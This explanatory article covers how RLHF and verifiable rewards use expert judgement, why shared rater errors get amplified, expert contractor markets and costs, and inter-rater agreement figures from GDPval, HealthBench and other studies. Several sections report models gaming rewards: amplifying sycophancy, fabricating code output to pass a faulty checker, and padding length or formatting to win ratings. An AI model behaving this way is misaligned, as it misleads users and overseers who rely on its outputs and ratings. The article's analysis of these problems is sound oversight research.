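# Getting reliable human feedback when AI models match domain experts

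## How human judgement trains a model, and what expert-level output changes

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency but no particular tendency to answer questions well. Developers therefore add a later stage in which people judge the model's work, and they train the model to produce work that people judge better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well under a reward learned from people's judgements.

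A careful layperson could spot many of the mistakes early chatbots made. Models now draft contracts, work through diagnoses and write proofs, so developers pay lawyers, doctors and mathematicians to judge the output. This works as long as the experts can tell good work from bad. It is less clear how useful their judgements are once the model's work is as good as their own, and that depends a good deal on how developers turn them into a training signal.

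### From comparisons to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the pipeline that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and a language model learns to imitate those answers. The model then produces several answers to a new prompt, and a rater picks the best one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those picks. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

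Raters compare because comparing is easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch, and because qualities like tone or politeness have no single correct version to imitate. But a comparison yields only "A beat B", and training needs a number. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

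Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers. Suppose it gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction, since only the difference matters. Equal scores predict an even split, and a difference of 3 predicts that 95 in 100 would choose A. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions are as close as possible to the choices raters made.

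This formula has no term for correctness. If 73 raters in 100 prefer an answer with the wrong drug dose to one with the right dose because it reads better, the best-fitting reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher.

Because the reward model is imperfect, developers train the language model in the last step to maximise its expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Without this penalty, as Liu and colleagues explain, the language model may drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model, but depends just as heavily on the raters.

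### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, reward can also come from an automatic check, and is then called a verifiable reward. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key, runs the code against a test suite, or passes a proof to a proof checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, traces the term to the training recipe for the open model Tülu 3 and its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

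The reward is usually 1 or 0, and a common algorithm credits each answer relative to the others for the same problem. If two answers out of eight pass, the average reward is 0.25. Subtracting that average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing answer a credit of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

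Such rewards cost little to produce, and nobody has to read the outputs. Human judgement enters earlier, when somebody writes the answer key, the tests and the rules for deciding whether two answers are the same. Those rules can be unreliable. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi review, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. For a treatment plan or a contract, there is often no answer key, so developers tend to fall back on human raters or on rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a person or an AI grader applies to each output.

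### What developers ask experts to do

So experts write model answers, grade outputs, and write grading criteria. Only writing model answers requires the expert to be better than the model. Imitation pulls a model towards whoever wrote the demonstrations, and a demonstration worse than what the model already produces pulls it down. (Better on that task, that is, with whatever time and tools the expert has. A lawyer with two days and a library may still beat a model that would embarrass her over an hour.)

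Grading a model's output takes less skill than demonstrating the task, because a grader must be able to see what is wrong with the work but doesn't have to be able to produce it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) compares the move from demonstrating to rating with the complexity classes P and NP, which are roughly the problems a computer can solve quickly and the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most people, for example, can check a completed sudoku faster than they can complete one. But some problems are hard even to check, and some AI outputs may likewise be too difficult for any person to evaluate.

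Writing criteria falls in between. An endocrinologist can list what a safe insulin plan must contain without writing the best possible plan herself. But she can list only what occurs to her, so a plan loses no marks for a failure she did not foresee.

Demonstrations, then, are the first casualty of expert-level output. Whether grading and criteria survive depends on what kind of mistakes the experts make.

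### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Random errors differ from rater to rater. For example, one doctor might make a mistake because they are tired, another might misread a line, and a third might get it right. Raters share systematic errors, as when every doctor in a group learned the same outdated guideline and applies it.

Adding raters reduces random error. If each of five doctors is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 25 doctors, this rises to about 98%. Even without a vote, random error does limited harm to a reward model. If a fifth of the choices are flipped at random for the pair above, where 73 of 100 raters prefer A, the split becomes 64 to 36 and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but A still scores higher. But if the doctors all rely on the same outdated guideline, they make the same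 mistake, and a majority of 25 is no more accurate than one doctor.

Real raters make both kinds of error. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 crowdworkers checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time on average, and a majority vote over about five and a half ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. If the mistakes had been independent and every sentence equally hard, a vote of five such raters would have been right about 90% of the time. This estimate is rough, but the gap suggests that many raters got the same sentences wrong.

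Paying for more ratings from the same pool will not close that gap. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that when a procedure consults a human many times, repeated sampling can overcome noise, but systematic errors require different questions.

### Why training finds the shared errors

Training makes systematic error worse than a fixed percentage of wrong labels, because the model changes in response to the judge.

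Suppose a model's legal memos contain 100 mistakes, of which a reviewing lawyer would catch 80. The model loses reward for those 80, and training removes all but, say, 5 of them. The 20 she misses don't reduce its reward, so they stay. The memos now contain 25 mistakes instead of 100, but the lawyer catches only one in five, down from four in five, even though she is no worse at her job. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in AI-written safety research, too, optimising for human approval leaves errors concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

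That story assumes that the missed mistakes merely survive. They can also multiply. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study models that agree with a user's false belief, and their starting point is the exact solution of the RLHF objective with its brake:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how hard training pushes the model toward high-scoring answers, and a weaker brake means a larger β. Suppose a model flatters the user's mistake in 10% of its answers, and raters like flattery enough that the reward model scores it one point above a correction. The flattering share rises to 23% at β = 1, 69% at β = 3 and 94% at β = 5, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed.

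Shapira and colleagues prove the more general result that optimisation increases a behaviour exactly when, among the starting model's own answers, that behaviour correlates positively with the exponential weight e^(β × reward). Optimisation therefore cannot amplify a flawed answer that the starting model never produces. A reward that favours correct answers on average can still increase flawed ones under strong optimisation, because the exponential gives so much weight to a few flawed answers with extremely high scores.

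Experiments with planted errors show the same asymmetry. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic, where the true answers are known, and sabotaged the checker in various ways. Random mistakes slowed learning but barely changed final performance. A checker that wrongly rejected correct answers in one format also caused only delay, since the models learned to avoid that format. Wrongly accepting bad answers could do more harm. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%, against 85.6% with an accurate checker (the figures are from Gupta and Joshi's review). When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, and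 accuracy could collapse even when the rate of false acceptances was initially very low.

Random error in rewards is not always harmless. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped. Human raters can also reward superficial features. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that a rater who is tired or cannot follow the content may assume that longer answers are better. A model can then earn higher ratings by learning to write at length, which is much easier than learning medicine.

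### What changes at expert level

Here, a model "matches experts" on a kind of task when expert raters, without knowing which work is which, prefer the model's about as often as a human professional's. In GDPval, a benchmark covering 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, a domain expert sees a task and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and ranks them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a blinded pairwise comparison. A model can match experts in this sense without being able to do the whole job. The definition is also a little circular, because it relies on the expert judgement whose reliability is in doubt.

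Tests with known answers avoid this circularity, and in late 2026 models scored well above people on some of them. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that its diagnostic system solved 83% of very hard published cases, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. This was a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that it did not show how patients would fare. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, a study by the expert-data company Mercor, Barton (2026) gave four simplified accounting tasks to 12 junior accountants, who averaged about 37%. Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right. But Kan, Megalaa and Patel's *GDPx* (2026) reports that the best model scores just 12% on a benchmark of very hard work in fields from chip design to law. A low score does not by itself show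 that human experts would do better.

A rater bias that does little damage when two answers differ widely in quality can decide the verdict when they are close. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a mild preference for length might add half a point to the longer answer's score. If the shorter answer is better by 2 points, it wins with probability sigmoid(2 − 0.5), or 82%. If the model improves until both answers are good and the shorter one is better by only 0.3 points, it wins with probability sigmoid(0.3 − 0.5), or 45%. Raters then pick the worse answer more often than not, and the reward model learns to score length as though it were quality. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same panel could give a sound signal on weak models and a misleading one on strong models.

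When two answers differ only in polish, choosing the worse one does little harm. The choice matters more when the answers look nearly equal only because the rater has missed something, such as a drug interaction or a clause that a court would strike out.

How often that happens depends on the task. Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp when success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, and fuzzy when the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. They count ordinary writing among the fuzzy tasks that people supervise well. Fuzzy tasks become dangerous when human judgement on them is systematically flawed.

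One response is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well alone. Many researchers call it scalable oversight, a name that Jain and colleagues avoid because it can also mean overseeing a very large number of outputs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives the example of a contract several thousand pages long, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second model, trained to find flaws, points to a few lines, and a lawyer decides whether they are flawed. This makes her task manageable, provided that she can tell a real flaw from a persuasive false alarm and that the second model has not missed important flaws.

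## Recruiting experts and buying their judgement

Hiring a lawyer to check even a few flagged clauses is expensive, and somebody first has to find her, confirm that she is a lawyer and agree a rate. AI companies publish little about how they recruit experts for training data, but they are more open about how they do it for tests. The fullest account is in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced OpenAI's benchmark of the same name. The benchmark is used to measure models, not to train them, but a developer who wanted to train on experts' verdicts would need most of the same steps.

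### From applicant to reviewer

OpenAI asked for at least four years in the occupation and a résumé showing promotion, recognition and management responsibility. Applicants then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than one in ten applicants contributed tasks. These contributors had 14 years of experience on average, and there were at least five in each of the 44 occupations.

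Each expert wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a legal memo or a spreadsheet. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. An OpenAI model screened each submission for obvious problems, such as a missing file or a task that looked as if it would take only five minutes, but the experts could ignore its comments. People then reviewed the task in at least three stages. A generalist checked it against the project's rules, someone from the same occupation checked that a colleague could do the job with the information supplied, and another expert sent it back to the author for changes until it was good enough. Each task had an average of five human reviews.

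Most reviewers had started as task writers. OpenAI's researchers read all the early tasks, picked the people who consistently wrote good ones and trained them to review. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and trained more reviewers.

### Over an hour per comparison

OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks publicly and paid additional experts to grade models on them in blinded comparisons. Graders had both the request and the reference files, and explained each ranking in writing. OpenAI collected three attempts at each task from each model, and three graders compared each attempt with the human professional's work, giving nine comparisons per task for each model.

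The average comparison took over an hour. Graders new to a task needed 109 minutes, while a professional needed 404 minutes to do the task from scratch, so checking the work was only about 3.7 times faster than doing it.

The time experts spend reviewing a model's work limits how much time it can save. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times faster than the professionals. But when Patwardhan and colleagues added the time an expert would need to review each piece and redo the inadequate ones, the speed-up fell to 1.12 times. Even if no piece needed redoing, the speed-up could be at most 3.7 times, because an expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each one.

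The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. An expert with strong feelings about machine-written work could sometimes guess which piece a model had written and mark it down.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so it is 0 if they prefer opposite sides and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. Agreement between experts averaged 71%. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to imitate the experts, and its agreement with them was 66%.

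The paper describes the automated grader's agreement with experts as only 5% below the human figure, which slightly overstates how well the grader did. Chance agreement is 50%, so the experts beat chance by 21 points and the grader by 16. The grader also agreed less with experts about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, and OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not handle them reliably. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human grading.

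The experts agreed most about weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The 71% average includes models as weak as GPT-4o, so it probably overstates how often the same experts would agree about the models of late 2026.

OpenAI also asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's. In about 23% of these second ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. In about 29%, the expert called it bad or catastrophic, and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". The procedure provides no way to tell which expert was right when the two disagreed.

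The experts' written reasons show that they rewarded presentation as well as accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1, the top model in the paper, stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. GPT-5 then gained 5 percentage points from a new prompt that consisted mostly of instructions to check its formatting. Clients do care about layout, so the experts had some reason to reward it. But a developer who trained a model on these verdicts would be partly rewarding layout, which the model can improve without learning any more law.

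### The scores since 2025

In the original paper, 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work won or tied against the professional's. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives more of the chart: 38.8% for GPT-5, 34.1% for o3 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. (TechRadar describes these as the times the AI did better than the expert, but the paper's figure for Claude includes ties.)

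The scores then rose quickly. Arora's *GDPVAL* (2025) discusses a score of 70.9% in December 2025, and the *GDPval* conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues (2026) puts the top model at roughly 74%. The most recent scores of this kind are from April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* listed 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI's later announcements omit the wins-or-ties score. *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead lists GDPval-AA v2, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, and the results tables in *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval row.

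A rotating panel of AI models judges the work in GDPval-AA v2. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports the results as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, with human work fixed at 1000. GPT-5.5 scored 1531 and Claude Fable 5 scored 1818, which under the usual chess formula means they would beat the human work about 95% and 99% of the time. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-5.5 was 84.9%, even with ties counted as wins. The two tests gave the model different tools and settings, so the AI judges may not have caused the gap, but a developer would want to know whether they did before replacing experts with them.

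The current version, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 1866. It anchors its scale to a DeepSeek model at 1600 instead of human work at 1000, so the score doesn't directly measure a lead over professionals.

### The contractor market

AI developers mostly buy expert work through intermediaries. The largest include Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Handshake, a careers network for students that entered the business in 2025. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026), a feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains where the demand came from. Scale AI, Surge AI and others had hired thousands of people to write and score chatbot replies. The resulting chatbots sounded clever but were often too unreliable to be useful. Automatic checks helped models improve at programming, but no such checks existed for financial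 analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write down what good work looks like.

Mercor is the best documented of the four. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies, and it changed its business when AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce training data. Investors valued it at $10 billion in 2025. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to Lora Kelley's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, 2026).

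Judging by those numbers, most of the work is part-time. Sacra, a market-research firm, puts the number of contractors active each week at 30,000. If that is right, the average contractor earns about $930 a week, or roughly ten hours' pay at the $90 average hourly rate on Mercor's website. Mercor also advertises more than 5 million experts there, so fewer than one in a hundred would be working in a given week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the people doing this kind of work as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, recent graduates with advanced degrees, and people with full-time jobs who do it in their off-hours. Few of them sound as experienced as GDPval's experts, who average 14 years in the job.

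Pay varies enormously. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, puts the going rate for specialised professionals at $100 an hour or more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys four times that. Advertised rates include:

| Work | Hourly rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | $400 | PYMNTS |
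| Emergency physician | $100–200 | Mercor |
| Management consultant | $100 | Mercor |
| Software engineer | $70–110 | Mercor |
| Pay and benefits specialist | $65–115 | Mercor |
| Copywriter | from $45 | 凤凰网 |

Pay depends as much on the platform as on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise to US residents. On 4 December 2026, Surge AI offered $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance, and a smaller platform, Volga Partners, offered $24. Advertised rates don't show how many hours of work people get.

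The 凤凰网 feature follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to ChatGPT. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera about her résumé. A few weeks later Mercor offered her a job, on condition that she sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. She joined a Slack channel where several hundred people were inventing questions users might ask a chatbot. For each question they wrote an ideal answer, then a detailed list of what made it ideal. One task took several hours, and other workers reviewed the result. On her next project she graded real conversations on whether the chatbot followed instructions and struck the right tone. Many of the users were apparently people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

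### What direct grading costs

Nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks make 1,980 comparisons. At an hour each, scoring one model once takes about 2,000 hours, or a year's full-time work for one person. At $90 an hour, the experts earn about $178,000. Sacra estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of what Mercor charges, so the developer would pay roughly $255,000 to $297,000. With attorneys at $400 an hour, the experts' pay alone would be $792,000. If every comparison took the full 109 minutes, these times and costs would nearly double.

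A large developer can pay that for an occasional test, but training needs far more verdicts. A modest run with 10,000 prompts and 8 outputs for each would produce 80,000 outputs. If one expert spent an hour on each, grading would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work. The experts would earn $7.2 million, and the developer would pay between $10 million and $12 million. With three graders per output, as in GDPval, the developer would pay between $31 million and $36 million.

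A leading AI company could afford this once. The labour exists too, since Mercor's daily payouts would buy about 44,000 hours at $90 an hour. But reinforcement learning also needs the verdicts quickly, because the model changes after each round of grading and the experts must then judge what the new version writes. If the developer updates the model after every 100 prompts, the run has 100 rounds, each of which requires 800 verdicts from people in the right professions before the next can start. If the experts finish each round in one working day, the run takes about five months. Developers also do many runs, and some fail.

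So it makes sense to spend expert hours on things a developer can reuse. A reward model can score any number of outputs, and a rubric covers every output for its prompt. If each rubric takes three hours to write, 10,000 prompts need 30,000 expert hours, or $2.7 million in pay. Grading 800 outputs per prompt then takes no more expert time than grading 8. The drawback is that no expert reads the outputs.

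### When the expert asks a chatbot

People paid by the hour to write ideal answers have an obvious reason to let a chatbot write them. Estimates for doctors and lawyers are scarce, and the best-known evidence comes from lower-paid work. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that around 30% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarising task when nobody had told them not to. Asking workers not to use one and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. A physician earning $200 an hour has more to lose by getting caught than a crowdworker does, but today's chatbots are also far more tempting to use than those of 2023.

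A chatbot that is better than the individual experts can still make a panel worse. Take the earlier panel of five independent doctors, whose majority is right about 84% of the time. Suppose three of them secretly copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. Those three always vote together, so the panel's accuracy falls to 80% and its verdict is always the chatbot's, which the developer could have bought directly for a few cents. The doctors would also agree with each other more often, so a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality would think the panel had improved.

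Mercor's camera interview and background check help establish that a real professional opened the account, but they can't show who or what produced a later verdict. Monitoring software can catch a chatbot used on the same computer but not one used on a phone. Neither Mercor nor its customers have published figures on how much cheating these measures prevent. The closest thing to evidence is the crowdworker experiment, in which about half of the chatbot use persisted. Time records might be more useful. OpenAI's software logged how long GDPval's graders spent on each task, so a verdict reached in five minutes could be flagged for review if other graders took 109 minutes on similar work.

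### Paying for questions the model gets wrong

A developer learns little from tasks its model already does well, so some projects pay only for tasks that the current model fails. But a model can be marked as failing a task because the expert's reference answer is wrong.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions experts submit have a wrong reference answer, and the model always fails those. If the model answers half of the other 950 correctly, it fails 475 of them, and about 10% of the accepted questions are faulty. If it answers 90% correctly, it fails only 95, and 34% of the accepted questions are faulty. At 98%, it fails 19, and 72% are faulty. The experts are equally careful in all three cases, but this payment rule selects more strongly for their mistakes as the model improves.

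Something like this seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions. Its organisers offered prize money and screened out questions that leading models could answer. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. Artificial Analysis now also runs a refined set of 1,000 questions.

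The usual remedy is a second review by someone whose pay does not depend on the model failing. GDPval had five reviews and did not require tasks to make a model fail. Occupational experts rated the quality of its 220 public tasks at 4.47 out of 5 on average. This is encouraging, although people from the same profession may well share the task writer's blind spots.

### Missing context and sudden cancellations

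Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. Managers called the company "the client". Secrecy is understandable between competitors, but it makes judging harder. A two-page contract summary may be ideal for a chief executive and useless to the lawyer negotiating the contract, and a grader who doesn't know which one will read it has to guess. If most graders guess the same way, such as by preferring the more thorough version, their error is systematic and the model learns it.

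GDPval dealt with this by supplying the reference files and having someone from the occupation confirm that the request contained enough information. This seems to have worked fairly well, since graders considered 89% of the public tasks well specified and only 8% underspecified. When OpenAI shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, GPT-5's work got worse, but OpenAI did not test whether graders' verdicts got worse too.

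Katya's first project paused two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She had been counting on the money to rent a flat. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She expected this project to be cancelled too, so she worked until she had to sleep. Hers is only one case, but anyone who expects the work to disappear has an incentive to do as much as they can while it lasts, even when they are too tired to judge well. Each cancellation also disperses people who have just learned to apply the project's standards. The obvious remedy is to keep good graders and promote them, as OpenAI did with GDPval's reviewers, though OpenAI published no comparison with a pool that kept changing.

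### Credentials and skill at grading

Data companies advertise their experts' résumés because customers can check them. A long career is good evidence that someone can do the job, but weaker evidence that they can spot a mistake in fluent, well-formatted work, particularly one no human colleague would make. GDPval's selection had this weakness because it promoted people to reviewer for writing good tasks. Its graders had passed every check and still agreed only 71% of the time.

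A developer can test grading skill directly by mixing in known-answer tasks, such as a discharge summary with a dangerous drug combination planted in it, and checking which graders notice it. Crowdsourcing projects have long done this with short tasks, where a worker may see dozens of test items in a day.

Expert tasks take so long that a developer can test each contractor on only a few with known answers. A contractor who works ten hours a week and spends over an hour on each comparison completes fewer than ten a week. If one in ten has a known answer, she sees about one a week, and after three months the developer has only a dozen results to judge her by. The developer could use shorter test tasks, but spotting an error planted in a single paragraph is a different skill from finding one in a long report. Someone also has to plant errors that are as hard to spot as the model's own, which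 gets more difficult as the model improves.

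## How far experts agree with one another

Expert tasks with known answers are scarce, so developers often check graders against one another. A verdict seems more trustworthy if two doctors reach it independently. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, but that average doesn't show what they disagreed about or whether they were right when they agreed.

### Where physicians split

The largest body of evidence comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Physicians judged whether a chatbot's response met a written criterion, for example on when to refer someone to emergency care. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. About 94% of cases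 had exactly two graders, so there was usually no majority to settle a disagreement.

Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of their disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variation in verdicts into parts, the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was a residual that depended on the particular case. Seven physicians had unusual grading patterns, but removing their votes lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

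The 81.8% residual includes differences between responses as well as disagreement between physicians, because Borgohain and Mariathas's statistical model has no term for the response itself. If one response sends a patient with chest pain to hospital and another doesn't, and every physician marks them accordingly, that variation is included in the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas largely interpret the residual as disagreement, but the split rate allows a rough correction. For yes-or-no verdicts, disagreement within cases contributes half the split rate, or about 0.11, to a total variance of 0.18. On that basis, a little over 70% of the residual is disagreement, and the rest is differences between responses that both physicians recognized.

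Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. They split on 1.9% of cases where more than 94% of verdicts were passes, and on 38.5% where fewer than half were. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the pass rate comes from the same verdicts as the splits, and a response with a middling pass rate can have more splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas calculated the pass rate without the case in question, the pattern remained but explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

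Their most useful finding concerns missing information. A separate group process had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases where physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Medicine itself has no clear answer | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 28.0% |

Missing context multiplied the odds of disagreement between physicians by 2.55, while real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. This may be because two physicians can agree that a good response should acknowledge mixed evidence on a treatment. But if nobody has mentioned whether the patient is pregnant, each physician has to imagine a patient, and they may imagine different ones.

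The comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians applied. Physicians split more often on criteria about asking for more context (30%) than on any other group, so some of the gap may come from the criteria. Missing context also explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but a developer can fix it by supplying the patient's history before paying for a third opinion.

Most splits remain hard to predict. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a model using features such as word count and response length could identify the split one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So a developer cannot easily tell in advance which cases need extra graders.

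### Agreement beyond chance

Physicians who pass most responses will often agree by luck. HealthBench's physicians passed 77% of responses. Two people passing responses at random at that rate would agree 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of the time. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

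Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. For HealthBench, observed agreement of 77.5% and chance agreement of 64.6% give a kappa of (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or roughly 0.36. The physicians' agreement was therefore only about a third of the way from chance to perfect. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two raters.

Percent agreement and kappa can differ widely for the same panel. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians gave the same verdict on 84% of answers on average, with a mean kappa of 0.61. The gap was widest for two small models that rarely answered correctly, because physicians who mark nearly every answer wrong will agree often, regardless of their skill.

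Kappa can also understate agreement when raters give nearly every item the same verdict. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of exam-style engineering problems and asked experts to approve the templates that generate them. The experts approved nearly all of them, which made the agreement expected by chance so high that kappa was 0.589. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided verdicts, was 0.914. So a kappa of 0.6 on one set of tasks may reflect better grading than a kappa of 0.7 on another.

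With a small panel, the result also depends on who is in it. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), one clinician agreed with the study's author at a kappa of 0.88 and with a second clinician at 0.47, on the same 50 items.

### Agreement depends on the question

EngTrace also allows a clean comparison, because the same engineers answered several questions about the same work. Fifteen engineers, three for each branch of engineering, labelled 300 AI-written solutions. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.966 on whether the final answer was correct, 0.880 on whether the solution reached the required intermediate quantities, and 0.781 on whether each step was right. Checking a final answer only means seeing whether it matches, but to judge a step, an engineer has to decide whether an unfamiliar route is valid and whether a slip counts as an error.

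Gull and colleagues then had each engineer relabel seven solutions without seeing the earlier labels. The engineers' new labels agreed with their old ones at a kappa of 0.828, not much higher than the agreement between engineers on steps. A good part of the disagreement between engineers may therefore come from each engineer's own inconsistency. HealthBench has no comparable figure because no physician graded the same case twice.

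Medicine rarely offers anything as clear as a final answer. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, created a Chinese benchmark in which each medical case comes with 30 yes-or-no criteria. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded the same responses from 11 models, making 82,500 matched pairs of decisions. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts however common each one is. For "met", the calculation is:

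F1 = 2 × (criteria both groups marked met) / (criteria group 1 marked met + criteria group 2 marked met)

The same formula applied to "not met" gives a second F1, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose that, of 100 criteria, both groups mark 41 as met and 36 as not met, and they disagree on the other 23. The F1 scores are 0.78 for "met" and 0.76 for "not met", so the macro-F1 is 0.77.

That is also the average Zheng and colleagues found across the 11 models, which implies that the groups agreed on about 77% of criteria, almost exactly the HealthBench rate. But the Chinese physicians marked only about half of the criteria as met, so they would agree less often by chance, and their kappa would be about 0.54.

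Agreement between physicians, measured by macro-F1, ranged from 0.837 on DeepSeek V3.2's responses to 0.706 on Kimi K2.5's. The low scores often came from responses that were broadly plausible but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician gives credit for an implied warning, while another wants it stated. However, different physicians graded different models, so some of the range may reflect the graders. GPT-5.2, the best model on the benchmark, had the second-highest agreement, so experts don't always disagree more about better responses.

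Panels often report the reliability of their averaged rating, which can make individual experts look more reliable than they are. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) had five experts score each answer and reported intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. The correlation for the five-expert average was 0.94 on the Western diagnosis and 0.75 on advice about how to take the medicine. The standard formula for converting these to a single expert gives 0.76 and 0.37, which are the figures that apply to a developer who buys one rating per answer.

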